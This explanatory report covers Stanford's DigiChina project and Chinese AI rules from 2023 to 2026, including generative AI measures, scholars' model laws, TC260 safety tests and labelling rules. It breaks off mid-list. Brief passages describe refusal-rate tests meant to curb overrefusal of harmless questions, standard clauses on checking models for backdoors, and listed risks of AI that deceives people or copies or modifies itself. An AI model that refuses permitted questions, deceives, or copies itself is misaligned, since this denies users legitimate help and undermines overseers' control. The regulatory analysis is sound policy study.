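# DigiChina's work on Chinese AI governance, 2023 to 2025

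## What is DigiChina, and how much did it publish from 2023 to 2025?

DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy for English-language readers. Since 2017, it has covered subjects including China's cybersecurity law, its data rules, artificial intelligence (AI) and the official push for technological independence. Its editor-in-chief is Graham Webster, a Stanford research scholar who once reported on the Chinese internet from Beijing.

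Webster said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that a good deal of Chinese technology policy is public for anyone who reads Chinese, though people in Washington often assume it is secret. Chinese agencies post draft rules, final rules and technical standards online, and state media report on what the leaders discuss. Most foreign officials, journalists and AI researchers cannot read these sources, so their beliefs about Chinese AI governance depend heavily on what others choose to translate.

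### Origins and institutional home

DigiChina began informally, among people at several universities, think tanks and consultancies who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who didn't read Chinese. They then took the idea to New America, an American think tank. The cofounders included Webster, who worked at Yale Law School from 2012 to 2017, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University in the Netherlands. According to DigiChina, one of its first major translations was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, in which China's State Council (its cabinet) set the goal of reaching a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030.

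In June 2018 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which involved Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, gave the project $250,000 to enlarge its archive. In *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, Tim Hwang praised the translation of the 2017 plan and described the contributors as volunteer translators and subject specialists. The Ford Foundation later became the main funder. Webster said in the Stanford interview that Ford's grant would keep the project running for two years, and DigiChina still names Ford as its major source of funding.

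Graham Webster brought DigiChina to Stanford in 2019, according to his staff biography at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). From June 2019, DigiChina was a joint project of New America's Cybersecurity Initiative and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. By February 2024, its publications described it solely as a Stanford project.

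DigiChina probably moved from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center to CISAC by early 2024. Both centers belong to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. According to DigiChina's *Cyber Policy Center Launch* page, Webster presented the partnership with New America at the Cyber Policy Center's opening, together with Andrew Grotto, director of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. The center's *DigiChina* page still lists the project under that program, and the footer of DigiChina's website still has the center's address, probably left over from before the move. But Webster's author's note in a DigiChina report of February 2024 places DigiChina at CISAC, as does his biography as of August 2026. CISAC's *Forum* page also points readers to comments that DigiChina published after a conference in July 2026.

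DigiChina has a small staff and many outside contributors. By late 2020, more than 40 people had contributed, including professors, students and analysts with experience in government or industry. Tianyu Fang, a student editor, wrote the newsletter with Webster in early 2023. An editor's note to Zac Haluza's *How to Rebuild China's 'Innovation System'* (2023) introduces him as a new associate editor who also writes his own newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Outside specialists matter most in the DigiChina Forum, a set of short invited comments on one new Chinese document or event. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's 2025 remarks about AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, eight people commented, and Webster added footnotes where their translations differed from the published English version.

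### Regulators, laws, measures and standards

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the party-state regulator of online content and data, and it led the drafting of China's generative AI rules. Its powers overlap with those of other agencies. According to the Asia Society, the film and television regulator approves new programmes, but the CAC can censor the same material online. The CAC also acts against individual companies. According to DigiChina, it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing firm DiDi in July 2021, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market. On 31 March 2023, it announced a review of the American chipmaker Micron. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) includes a full English translation of the notice.

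TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the detailed requirements for generative AI services and works closely with the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes TC260 as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI without rushing to issue more binding rules.

China's national legislature passes laws, which usually state duties in general terms. A regulator such as the CAC then issues "measures" or "provisions", which also bind companies and set the procedures and thresholds. Technical standards go into finer detail. Many are formally voluntary, but companies consult them to work out what a regulator will accept.

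The rules on sending data out of China show how much can depend on lower-level rules. *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) traces them to Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. It required operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store "important data" in China and undergo a security assessment before transferring it abroad, under regulations that did not yet exist. The CAC finished its measures on these assessments only in 2022. It was still unclear what counted as important data, and some organisations held back transfers as a precaution. A TC260 standard of March 2024 on classifying data includes an appendix to help identify it, though Sacks and colleagues expected more information from such standards, "if not total clarity". A foreign reader with only a translation of the law would have known that a duty existed but very little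 about how to meet it.

Regulators usually publish a draft for comment first, and drafts change. The CAC's draft data provisions of September 2023 suggested that the government would notify companies if they held important data. In the final text of March 2024, the CAC kept a similar assurance but also told companies to identify and declare such data themselves. Sacks and colleagues found the two hard to reconcile. The generative AI rules that DigiChina translated in April 2023 were also a draft, so they may differ from the final version.

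### Choosing the English word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". It means security in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", but clearly means safety at an international summit on AI safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) discusses this ambiguity at some length, because China had just presented a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The new body was a consortium of eight existing Chinese institutions, called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name, which Meinhardt and Webster translate as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first. They also note that *anquan* is politically loaded in China, since balancing it against development is one of Xi's core messages, and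 that Chinese policy thinkers had worked on AI "security" in senses that differ from what foreigners now mean by AI safety.

In 2018 DigiChina used the word "secure" to translate *anquan* in Xi's call for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In the 2025 forum, two contributors from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, quoted the same phrase with the word "safe". Webster acknowledges in a footnote to their comment that the right English is "rarely perfect" and varies by context. A reader who compared only the English versions could wrongly conclude that Xi had moved from security to safety in those seven years, when he had repeated the same phrase.

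*Zizhu* (自主) poses a different translation problem, because it can mean "independent" or "indigenous." Xi used it in 2025 when he called for a system of AI hardware and software that would be *zizhu* and controllable, and one contributor to the forum, Paul Triolo, wrote "independent/indigenous" to cover both. DigiChina generally uses one word or the other, according to Webster's note, and the clear meaning is freedom from troublesome foreign dependence or interference. But "indigenous" suggests that Chinese firms made the technology, while "independent" suggests only that no foreign government can cut it off. Foreign software under a free licence might count as independent but hardly as indigenous, so the choice of word affects how much foreign technology Beijing seems to want to replace.

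### Output from 2023 to 2025

DigiChina published at least 13 pieces from 2023 to 2025, counting all its work on technology policy but not newsletters or events. In the first, DigiChina (2023) asked its specialists whether Beijing's regulatory campaign against big technology companies had ended. DigiChina produced the last, *Beyond DeepSeek*, with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. It is a brief on open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. The entries dated 12 April 2023, 23 August 2023 and 5 May 2025 use the date of the newsletter in which DigiChina announced the piece.

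| Date | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Whether the technology "crackdown" was over | Forum |
| 7 April 2023 | The CAC's review of Micron | Analysis, with a translated notice |
| 10 April 2023 | Reorganisation of China's science bureaucracy | Analysis |
| 12 April 2023 | The CAC's draft Measures for generative AI services | Own translation |
| April 2023 | The draft Measures | Forum |
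| August 2023 | The Model Law, a scholars' draft AI law | Guest translation |
| 23 August 2023 | The Model Law | Forum |
| 29 February 2024 | American and Chinese barriers to data transfers | Analysis |
| 25 October 2024 | China's revised rules on outbound data | Analysis |
| 6 February 2025 | China's AI safety institute | Analysis |
| 5 May 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo on AI | Forum |
| 17 October 2025 | Chinese terms for AI agents | Analysis |
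| 16 December 2025 | China's open-weight models | Analysis |

Seven of the 13 date from 2023, two from 2024 and four from 2025. Eight are directly about AI, and none of those appeared in 2024. The true total may be higher, since DigiChina introduced Haluza's article of 10 April 2023 as the first in a series.

DigiChina published far more commentary than translation. The draft Measures are the only document in the table that DigiChina's own people translated as a separate publication. The CAC released the draft on 11 April 2023, and DigiChina's newsletter announced the English text the next day. For other documents, DigiChina often relied on other translators. The Politburo forum used a version from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The October 2024 essay cites DigiChina's own English text of the CAC's 2022 data measures, but for the 2024 provisions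 that succeeded them it refers readers to the website China Law Translate.

The two 2024 pieces deal with AI only marginally. Sacks, Luo and Webster (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, list 21 actions and proposals, 12 American and nine Chinese, that restrict or could restrict data flows between the two countries. The newest, an executive order President Biden had issued the day before publication, created the first power to block transfers of Americans' data to particular countries. A proposed American rule would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. In China, most companies that had applied for a security assessment under the 2022 measures still had no approval a year after those measures took effect. The October essay discusses the CAC's attempt to fix this. For personal information that is not sensitive, the March 2024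 provisions raised the threshold for an assessment from 100,000 people to 1 million, counted from the start of the current year instead of the previous one. Transfers covering fewer than 100,000 people needed no procedure. Sacks and colleagues saw real relief for small and medium-sized firms and much less for large ones, in a country with about 1.09 billion internet users. They could not yet tell how officials would judge whether a transfer was "necessary", or how far local free trade zones could loosen the rules.

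DigiChina published thirteen pieces from 2023 to 2025, or four or five a year, which is slower than its earlier pace. According to the Stanford interview with Webster, the project had produced "more than 80" translations and analyses, which works out to something over 20 a year from 2017 to autumn 2020. The interview is undated, but the Stanford Cyber Policy Center lists it among items from October and November 2020, and Webster discusses a second Trump administration and a Biden administration as equally open possibilities, which puts it before the result of that year's election.

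I would not lean hard on that ratio.

The older figure may count every article in a collection separately. DigiChina's October 2019 special report appeared online as eight articles, while the map of 21 data measures counts as one piece in the table. DigiChina's archive also holds older translations from another website, China Copyright & Media, and it is unclear whether the 80 include them. Differences in counting would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. Neither DigiChina nor Stanford appears to have explained it.

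DigiChina continued to publish after 2025. In June 2026 its home page still led with the open-weight brief from December 2025, but a month later DigiChina published a *Forum* on the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026. Five specialists commented, including Johanna Costigan, who had written for DigiChina's 2019 report and the Politburo forum and was by then its editor-at-large.

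## What did DigiChina's experts expect from the 2023 generative AI rules and an AI law?

DigiChina's commentators expected the draft Measures to heavily burden Chinese AI companies, mostly because of the CAC's proposed requirements for training data and chatbot output. The CAC softened many of these requirements within three months. The commentators also discussed a national AI law in August 2023, but China still had none in November 2026.

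### The draft Measures

When the CAC released the draft, ChatGPT was less than five months old and Chinese companies were hurrying to offer rival products. The comment period ran until 10 May 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated all 21 articles for DigiChina in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, with the Chinese original underneath.

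In their translation, Article 2 covered the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and the provision of services to the public in mainland China. Article 5 made providers responsible for their services' output as if they had produced it themselves. Providers included companies offering an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests to a model, so a developer would be responsible for text that appeared in another firm's app.

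Before launch, a provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and register its algorithm through the filing system that the CAC had created for recommendation algorithms (Article 6). Output had to reflect "Socialist Core Values", avoid a list of banned subjects such as separatism, and be "true and accurate" (Article 4). Under Article 7, providers were responsible for the legality of their training data sources. They had to exclude material that infringed intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

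If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods, not filtering alone (Article 15). Penalties came from existing laws, and where those set none, the CAC could fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, then roughly $1,500 to $15,000 (Article 20). It could also suspend the service, which a large company would have feared far more than the fine.

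### The April 2023 forum

In DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of CSET, who was one of the translators and sat on OpenAI's board, focused on data. Developers collect training text from across the internet, and the supply of text already limited the size of the best models. She thought Article 7 could conceivably give Chinese teams an advantage by pushing them to build better filters, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors.

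Toner found the API rule "appealingly simple", since European officials had puzzled for months over who should be responsible for a model that one company builds and another deploys. But a developer cannot control how its client designs an app or restricts its users. She also wondered why Article 2 mentioned research when the later articles covered only providers.

The translation may have caused part of that last puzzle. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call a widely circulated English version of Article 2 misleading, and that version's wording is almost exactly DigiChina's. On their reading, the rules would cover research and development only when they led to a public service. This reading seems better because the Chinese sentence has no "and" between its two halves, and one particle at the end governs both. Zou and Zhang (2025), however, in *Navigating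 China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describe the draft as reaching beyond public-facing services.

Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected to the draft's requirement that generated content be true. A language model learns patterns from text that contains both accurate and inaccurate statements, and it produces new text from those patterns without separately checking whether it is true. The draft also did not define "true", so Chen could not tell whether an incomplete answer, which can mislead by what it leaves out, would count as false.

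Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked why China needed the draft when the deep synthesis rules, which had taken effect only in January, covered almost the same technologies. The new definition mainly replaced "virtual scenes" with "code". He answered that the CAC had written the earlier rules with deepfakes in mind, before chatbots arrived. He called this approach "vertical" because each regulation targets one application. Its drawback is that regulators have to write another regulation whenever the technology or its use shifts, whereas the European Union's AI Act covers most applications at once. But the CAC could also write rules quickly because it had tools to reuse, above all the algorithm filing.

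Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought China's older methods of censorship, such as blocking websites and search terms, would not work on chatbots, which compose a new answer to every question. Companies would have to build political limits into the model by choosing its training data and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it toward the ones they prefer. Too many limits would make the answers dull. Triolo doubted that the CAC had the technical knowledge to check any of this, and expected the rules to work at first mainly as a deterrent.

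Rogier Creemers saw little new in the content rules, which resembled those the CAC had written for other online media since 2014. He expected industrial policy to matter more. Baidu had already announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods for its chatbot Ernie, and people seldom ask such products for political opinions. He therefore expected Chinese generative AI to develop as narrower products for particular tasks, with government support for uses such as health care and teaching in poor rural areas.

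### What the CAC changed

Seven agencies, led by the CAC, issued the Interim Measures on 13 July 2023, effective 15 August. DigiChina does not appear to have translated them. English readers can use China Law Translate's version, on its website or as a plain-text copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The copy may lack the translators' notes, and AGORA's entry gives a "proposed" date a year after the rules were enacted, so the text is safer to rely on than the other information in the entry.

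| Subject | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: research, development and use of products; services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public only; an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy | Art. 4(4): output "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4(5): effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
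| Liability | Art. 5: providers, including API providers, answer as producers of the content | Arts. 9 and 22(2): the same, plus a service agreement with registered users |
| Assessment and filing | Art. 6: all services to the public | Art. 17: services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society |
| Training data | Art. 7: no infringing content; providers "ensure" accuracy and diversity | Art. 7: no infringement of others' rights; effective measures to increase accuracy and diversity |
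| Forbidden output | Art. 15: prevent a repeat within three months | Art. 14: stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no three-month limit |
| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | Art. 21: no amount |

Different translators wrote the English versions of the draft and final texts, so some apparent changes are only differences in translation. For instance, the Chinese word *anquan*, describing software, is "secure" in the draft and "safe" in the final text.

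Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to comments on the draft. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that could actually sway opinion or mobilise people, and the final rules closely match this proposal. The CAC also dropped the draft's explicit requirement that users give their real identities. Caroline Meinhardt, another forum contributor, had expected providers to tell users where their training data came from, but under the final Article 19 they explain this to inspectors, who must keep it confidential.

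Kimball Chen had warned about the truth clause "if enacted without revisions", and the CAC revised it. Article 4(1) still bans "fake and harmful information", so a provider can still break the rules by producing false output, but it no longer has to guarantee that every answer is true.

The new Article 2 clearly answers Toner's question about research. Her API problem remains unresolved because the CAC kept API providers within the definition but never said how a developer and its client should divide the blame. Her forecast about data is harder to judge because the CAC weakened the clause that worried her. Still, an official quoted in TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* said in July 2026 that Chinese companies had released open models with around a trillion parameters, which hardly suggests a severe shortage of data.

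How copyright law applied to AI training was still unclear three years later. A lawyer quoted in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article on the difficulties of legislating for AI, explains that the Interim Measures rank only as departmental rules. Judges may cite them when deciding how careful a provider should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding that training infringed copyright. For that, China would have to amend its copyright law or its courts would have to issue guidance.

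Sheehan's account has held up best. The CAC reused the algorithm filing in Article 17 and kept writing rules for one application at a time, including separate rules on labelling AI-made content. In December 2025 it proposed rules for AI that imitates a human personality and forms emotional relationships with users, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

Creemers was half right. Article 5 of the Interim Measures encourages generative AI in every industry, and the exemption in Article 2 helps companies that use it internally. But general-purpose chatbots did not give way to talking appliances. Zou and Zhang describe a "mushrooming" of applications for the general public from Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others. The political requirements Triolo described survived, and TC260 later wrote detailed requirements for applying the rules, but the text of a regulation cannot show whether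 the CAC can judge a model's inner workings.

### The Model Law

In mid-2023 the State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, published a model law as a reference for the drafters. Concordia AI organised the English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which DigiChina published as a guest translation without editing it for accuracy or style. It is therefore not equivalent to DigiChina's own text of the draft Measures. The translators noted that they rendered *anquan* as "safety", "security" or "safety/security", depending on what they thought each passage meant.

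The scholars' main regulatory tool was a negative list. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide a product on the list would need a government permit, while providers of other products would only have to file information. A new National AI Office would manage AI policy. The state body responsible for AI, presumably this office, would draw up the list, issue permits and investigate violations. Under Article 23, it would consider how important a product was to the economy and society, and how much harm an attack or misuse could cause.

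A company that wanted to build an AI system to control part of the electricity grid would need a permit before starting research and development, because such systems are on the list. Under Article 25, it would have to be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist staff, adequate premises and money, and working systems for quality control, data security, ethics review and emergencies. Under Article 26, it would have to submit proof of all this, along with technical documents and a security assessment report. The scholars did not explain how a company would assess a system that it may not yet develop.

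The office then has 10 working days for a preliminary review, in which it can ask for missing documents. If the file is complete, it must grant or refuse the permit within 45 days, or 55 with an extension. In the English text, the first period starts when the office is "receiving" the application and the second on the date of "accepting" it, but both words translate the same Chinese verb, *shouli* (受理). The two periods therefore overlap, and the whole review should take at most 55 days, unless the count pauses while the company looks for missing documents.

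Once the company has the permit, it must display the permit number on its product. It must apply again if an improvement to the system or a new group of users changes the risk (Article 29). Reapplying could easily become the most burdensome part of the law for a developer that updates its model every few months.

If the grid system had not been on the list, the company could have launched it first and filed the details within 10 working days. If it skipped a required permit, it could be fined up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. On revenue of 500 million yuan, the fine could reach 20 million yuan, 200 times the largest fine in the draft Measures. In both languages, the penalty clause, Article 63, mistakenly cites Article 32, on requests for clarification, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The numbering probably comes from an earlier version.

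Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to manage risks to national security and the public, set fair terms of use, help those companies comply, and stop serving any that seriously broke the law. They would also have to set up a supervisory body made up mostly of outsiders and publish a yearly social responsibility report. The scholars did not define "foundation model".

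### The August 2023 forum

Five specialists commented in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, and they disagreed about the negative list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought the approach flexible and pragmatic, though "hazy" about which capabilities would count as high-risk. Mingli Shi was more worried, warning that a long or vague list could hold back the technology that the scholars meant to protect from overregulation. Shi also wrote that the draft lacked details or criteria for the list. That is a little harsh, since Article 23 does give criteria, but they are so broad that they could fit a bank's fraud detector as well as the most advanced chatbot.

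Johanna Costigan saw the list as a source of clarity, because it would mark some AI as "off-limits" and leave companies free to pursue the rest. "Off-limits" overstates the restriction, since a listed product needs a permit but isn't banned. Another contributor, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart, pointed out that the draft had no list of banned applications. The closest provision to a ban is Article 59, which would let the authorities put foreign organisations that harm China's interests on a negative list and restrict or prohibit their AI activities.

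They also differed over the National AI Office. Shi compared the existing arrangement, in which several agencies claim the same territory, to the Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water. China's privacy law had given the CAC a coordinating role, but enforcement was still scattered among several bodies. The new office would therefore need its own powers to investigate and punish, and the older agencies would have to give up some of theirs. The Model Law hardly provides for that, since under Article 12 other departments need only cooperate closely. Qiheng Chen first wanted to know which harms from AI existing laws and regulators cannot deal with. Without an answer, it is hard to say where the office's authority should begin.

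Only Qiheng Chen raised open-source models. He welcomed the Model Law's separate duties for developers and providers, whom the Interim Measures had lumped together. But the Model Law treated a volunteer who released a model for free much like a large company selling access to one, and volunteers may not be able to afford ongoing compliance work. Sun and Zeng had found a similar problem in the draft Measures, since people who build on an open-source model often cannot find out what data it was trained on.

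Graham Webster warned in his introduction that scholars' drafts can fail to influence legislation. A team from the same academy had drafted a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort then stalled for years, and little of the draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

### Later drafts and the official law

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a further revision by Zhou Hui, Cao and colleagues issued in June 2025, keeps the negative list and adds a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. It also adds tax relief for smaller companies and incentives for open-source work, which partly addresses Qiheng Chen's complaint.

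Other scholars wrote competing drafts. CSET translated one from 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases, which is much more permissive than the approach in the Interim Measures. CSET's introduction calls it a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law", which could lead readers to mistake a scholars' proposal for a government text. Zhejiang University published another draft in October 2026. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many approvals before launch.

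The official law has moved much more slowly. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that two months later the State Council pledged to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. But under the Standing Committee's own plan for the year, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the responsible bodies would do the research and drafting, and lawmakers would take up a bill if circumstances allowed.

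Some Chinese scholars defend the delay. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a China Daily interview with two of them, argues that sector-specific rules fit varied risks better and give lawmakers experience for a general law later. Sheehan makes a similar case for the vertical approach.

The Supreme People's Court filled some of the gap in September 2026 with an opinion on AI disputes. A Tsinghua University law professor explained in 央视新闻's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a state television report, that liability for harm under the opinion depends on fault, and that those who release open-source models can avoid liability because they cannot control how others use the models. The opinion gave some relief to the open-source developers Qiheng Chen had worried about before any statute did.

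On 3 November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, again promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that the country still had no such law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session, having approved laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures passed.

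## Where could English readers find China's safety standards, global initiative and labelling rules?

China has no general AI law, so companies find most of their detailed duties in technical standards and in rules for single applications. DigiChina does not seem to have translated the main ones. Searches by title found no DigiChina translation of TC260's safety requirements for generative AI, the rules on labelling AI-made content, or the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement. DigiChina's known output does not include TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework either. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025), Webster said that translation had become "a little less important" to the project in recent years.

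English readers could find all four documents elsewhere, some more easily than others. Chinese bodies published their own English versions of the initiative and the framework, which are not binding. Readers depended on outside translators for the requirements and the labelling rules, which companies have to follow.

| Document | Chinese text public | English text from | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
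| Basic Safety Requirements | 29 February 2024 | CSET, 4 April 2024 | In practice, for services that must file |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | 30 June 2025 | CSET, 28 May 2026 | Formally voluntary |
| Labelling Measures | 14 March 2025 | China Law Translate | Yes |
| Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | 14 March 2025 | Geopolitechs | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October 2023 | Foreign ministry | No |
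| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | Foreign ministry, same day | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260, same day | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260, same day | No |

### The 2024 safety requirements

The Interim Measures require providers to improve their training data and stop forbidden output, but give no figures. The figures are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which CSET translated within five weeks. This is a technical document, which ranks below a national standard, but it has force because providers filing a generative AI service must assess the service against it and submit the report. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else.

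TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

The checks begin with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection. People then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the training data as a whole, and at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks. The company also runs keyword searches and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) over at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

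Elsewhere in the document, TC260 tells companies to filter out all illegal and unhealthy material, yet a sample of 4,000 items can pass the test with 160 failures. A sample of that size measures the overall failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but it is likely to miss rare, dangerous items. If one item in 100,000 contained instructions for a weapon, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of seeing none of them.

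Helen Toner feared that the draft Measures would keep Chinese training sets small. The 4% tolerance makes that less likely, but companies also need consent to use personal information and may not train on data in which they find copyright infringement. If applied strictly, the copyright clause could limit companies far more than the sampling test would.

To test a model's output, the company writes a bank of questions that covers all 31 risks and updates it monthly. The recommended minimum is 2,000 questions. The company has people check the model's answers, then checks answers by keyword, and then with a classifier. Each check uses at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks.

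The refusal tests use two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse. The company draws at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95%. The second contains questions the model should answer. The company again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. Without the second bank, a company could pass with a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics. TC260 therefore requires harmless questions on several sensitive subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, and recommends at least 20 on each.

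Suppose a company tests a homework chatbot. Human reviewers find 940 of its 1,000 answers clean, and the keyword and classifier checks give similar results, so it passes the output test. It also refuses 294 of the 300 questions it should refuse, nine more than required. But it refuses 27 of the 300 harmless questions, including several about the Qing dynasty, which is above the limit of 15. The company has probably set its filter too tightly. It has room to loosen the filter a little, because the chatbot gave 40 more clean answers than the output test requires.

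If a provider files without fixing a problem, it must mark the relevant provision "does not conform", explain why and describe its plan. The service is then assessed overall as partially meeting the requirements. TC260 does not say whether the authorities will accept such a filing.

TC260 also tells providers to watch for some risks for which there is no test. These are long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

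### The 2025 standard and the missing texts

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. The 90% pass rate for output is in the main text, but the sample sizes, the pass rates for the training data as a whole and the refusal thresholds are now in an appendix "for reference". This looks like a loosening, though regulators may well keep using the numbers because the standard is also meant to support filing.

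The main text no longer has the 2024 clauses on long-term risks and the security of chip supplies. It has new clauses on checking models for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger, and on models that run on a user's own device. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

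The standard went online two months after it was issued in April 2025. In a December 2025 survey of its translations, CSET (2025) reported that China's standards body often took months to publish the full text of new generative AI standards. CSET still could not find the full text of two companion standards, on data annotation and training data, that had been final since April. The main standard refers providers to both for more detail, so even people who read Chinese had an incomplete set.

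Translators who cannot find the final text of a standard have to wait or work from a draft. CSET translated the April 2024 drafts of both companion standards in October and November 2025, when the final versions already existed but were out of public view. A draft is much better than nothing, but it may differ from the final standard. The CAC rewrote much of the draft Measures in three months, and these drafts had a year in which to change.

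English readers waited 13 months for the main standard. The Chinese text was online for the last 11 of those months, so late publication in China explains only part of the delay. Meanwhile, English readers had CSET's translation of a May 2024 draft.

### The labelling rules

The CAC released the labelling rules and a matching national standard on 14 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), published when the rules took effect that September, reported that the CAC had issued them with three other agencies, responsible for industry, policing and broadcasting. China Law Translate's English version is on its website and in AGORA, where it is listed as the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).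 The rules bind companies, which can be penalised under existing laws for breaking them.

*China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from Geopolitechs, gives the standard in English. Standards whose numbers begin with "GB" are mandatory, while "GB/T" marks a recommended one, and Geopolitechs considers the mandatory kind almost equal to law. Its English text uses "should" for nearly every requirement, but because the standard is mandatory, most of these presumably mean "must". Readers of CSET's translations could mistake them for recommendations, which is what "should" marks in CSET's version of the 2024 requirements.

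A video generator must put a notice on the opening frame, at an edge or corner, saying that AI generated the video. The notice must stay up for at least two seconds, and the height of its letters must be at least 5% of the length of the frame's shorter side. For a video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the minimum letter height is 54 pixels.

The generator also writes a hidden label into the "AIGC" field of the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the video. The label contains the value 1, which means that AI definitely made the content, along with the company's name or code and a unique number for the video. A digital watermark in the picture itself is optional.

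The user may ask for a copy without the visible notice. The provider can supply one if its service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This exception covers only the visible notice, so the copy should still contain the metadata.

When the user posts the clip on a platform such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, they have to declare that AI made it. The platform checks the metadata as well, and what it displays depends on what it finds:

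- If the hidden label is there, the platform tells viewers that the clip is AI-generated.
- If the label is missing but the user has declared the clip, the platform says that it may be AI-generated (value 2).
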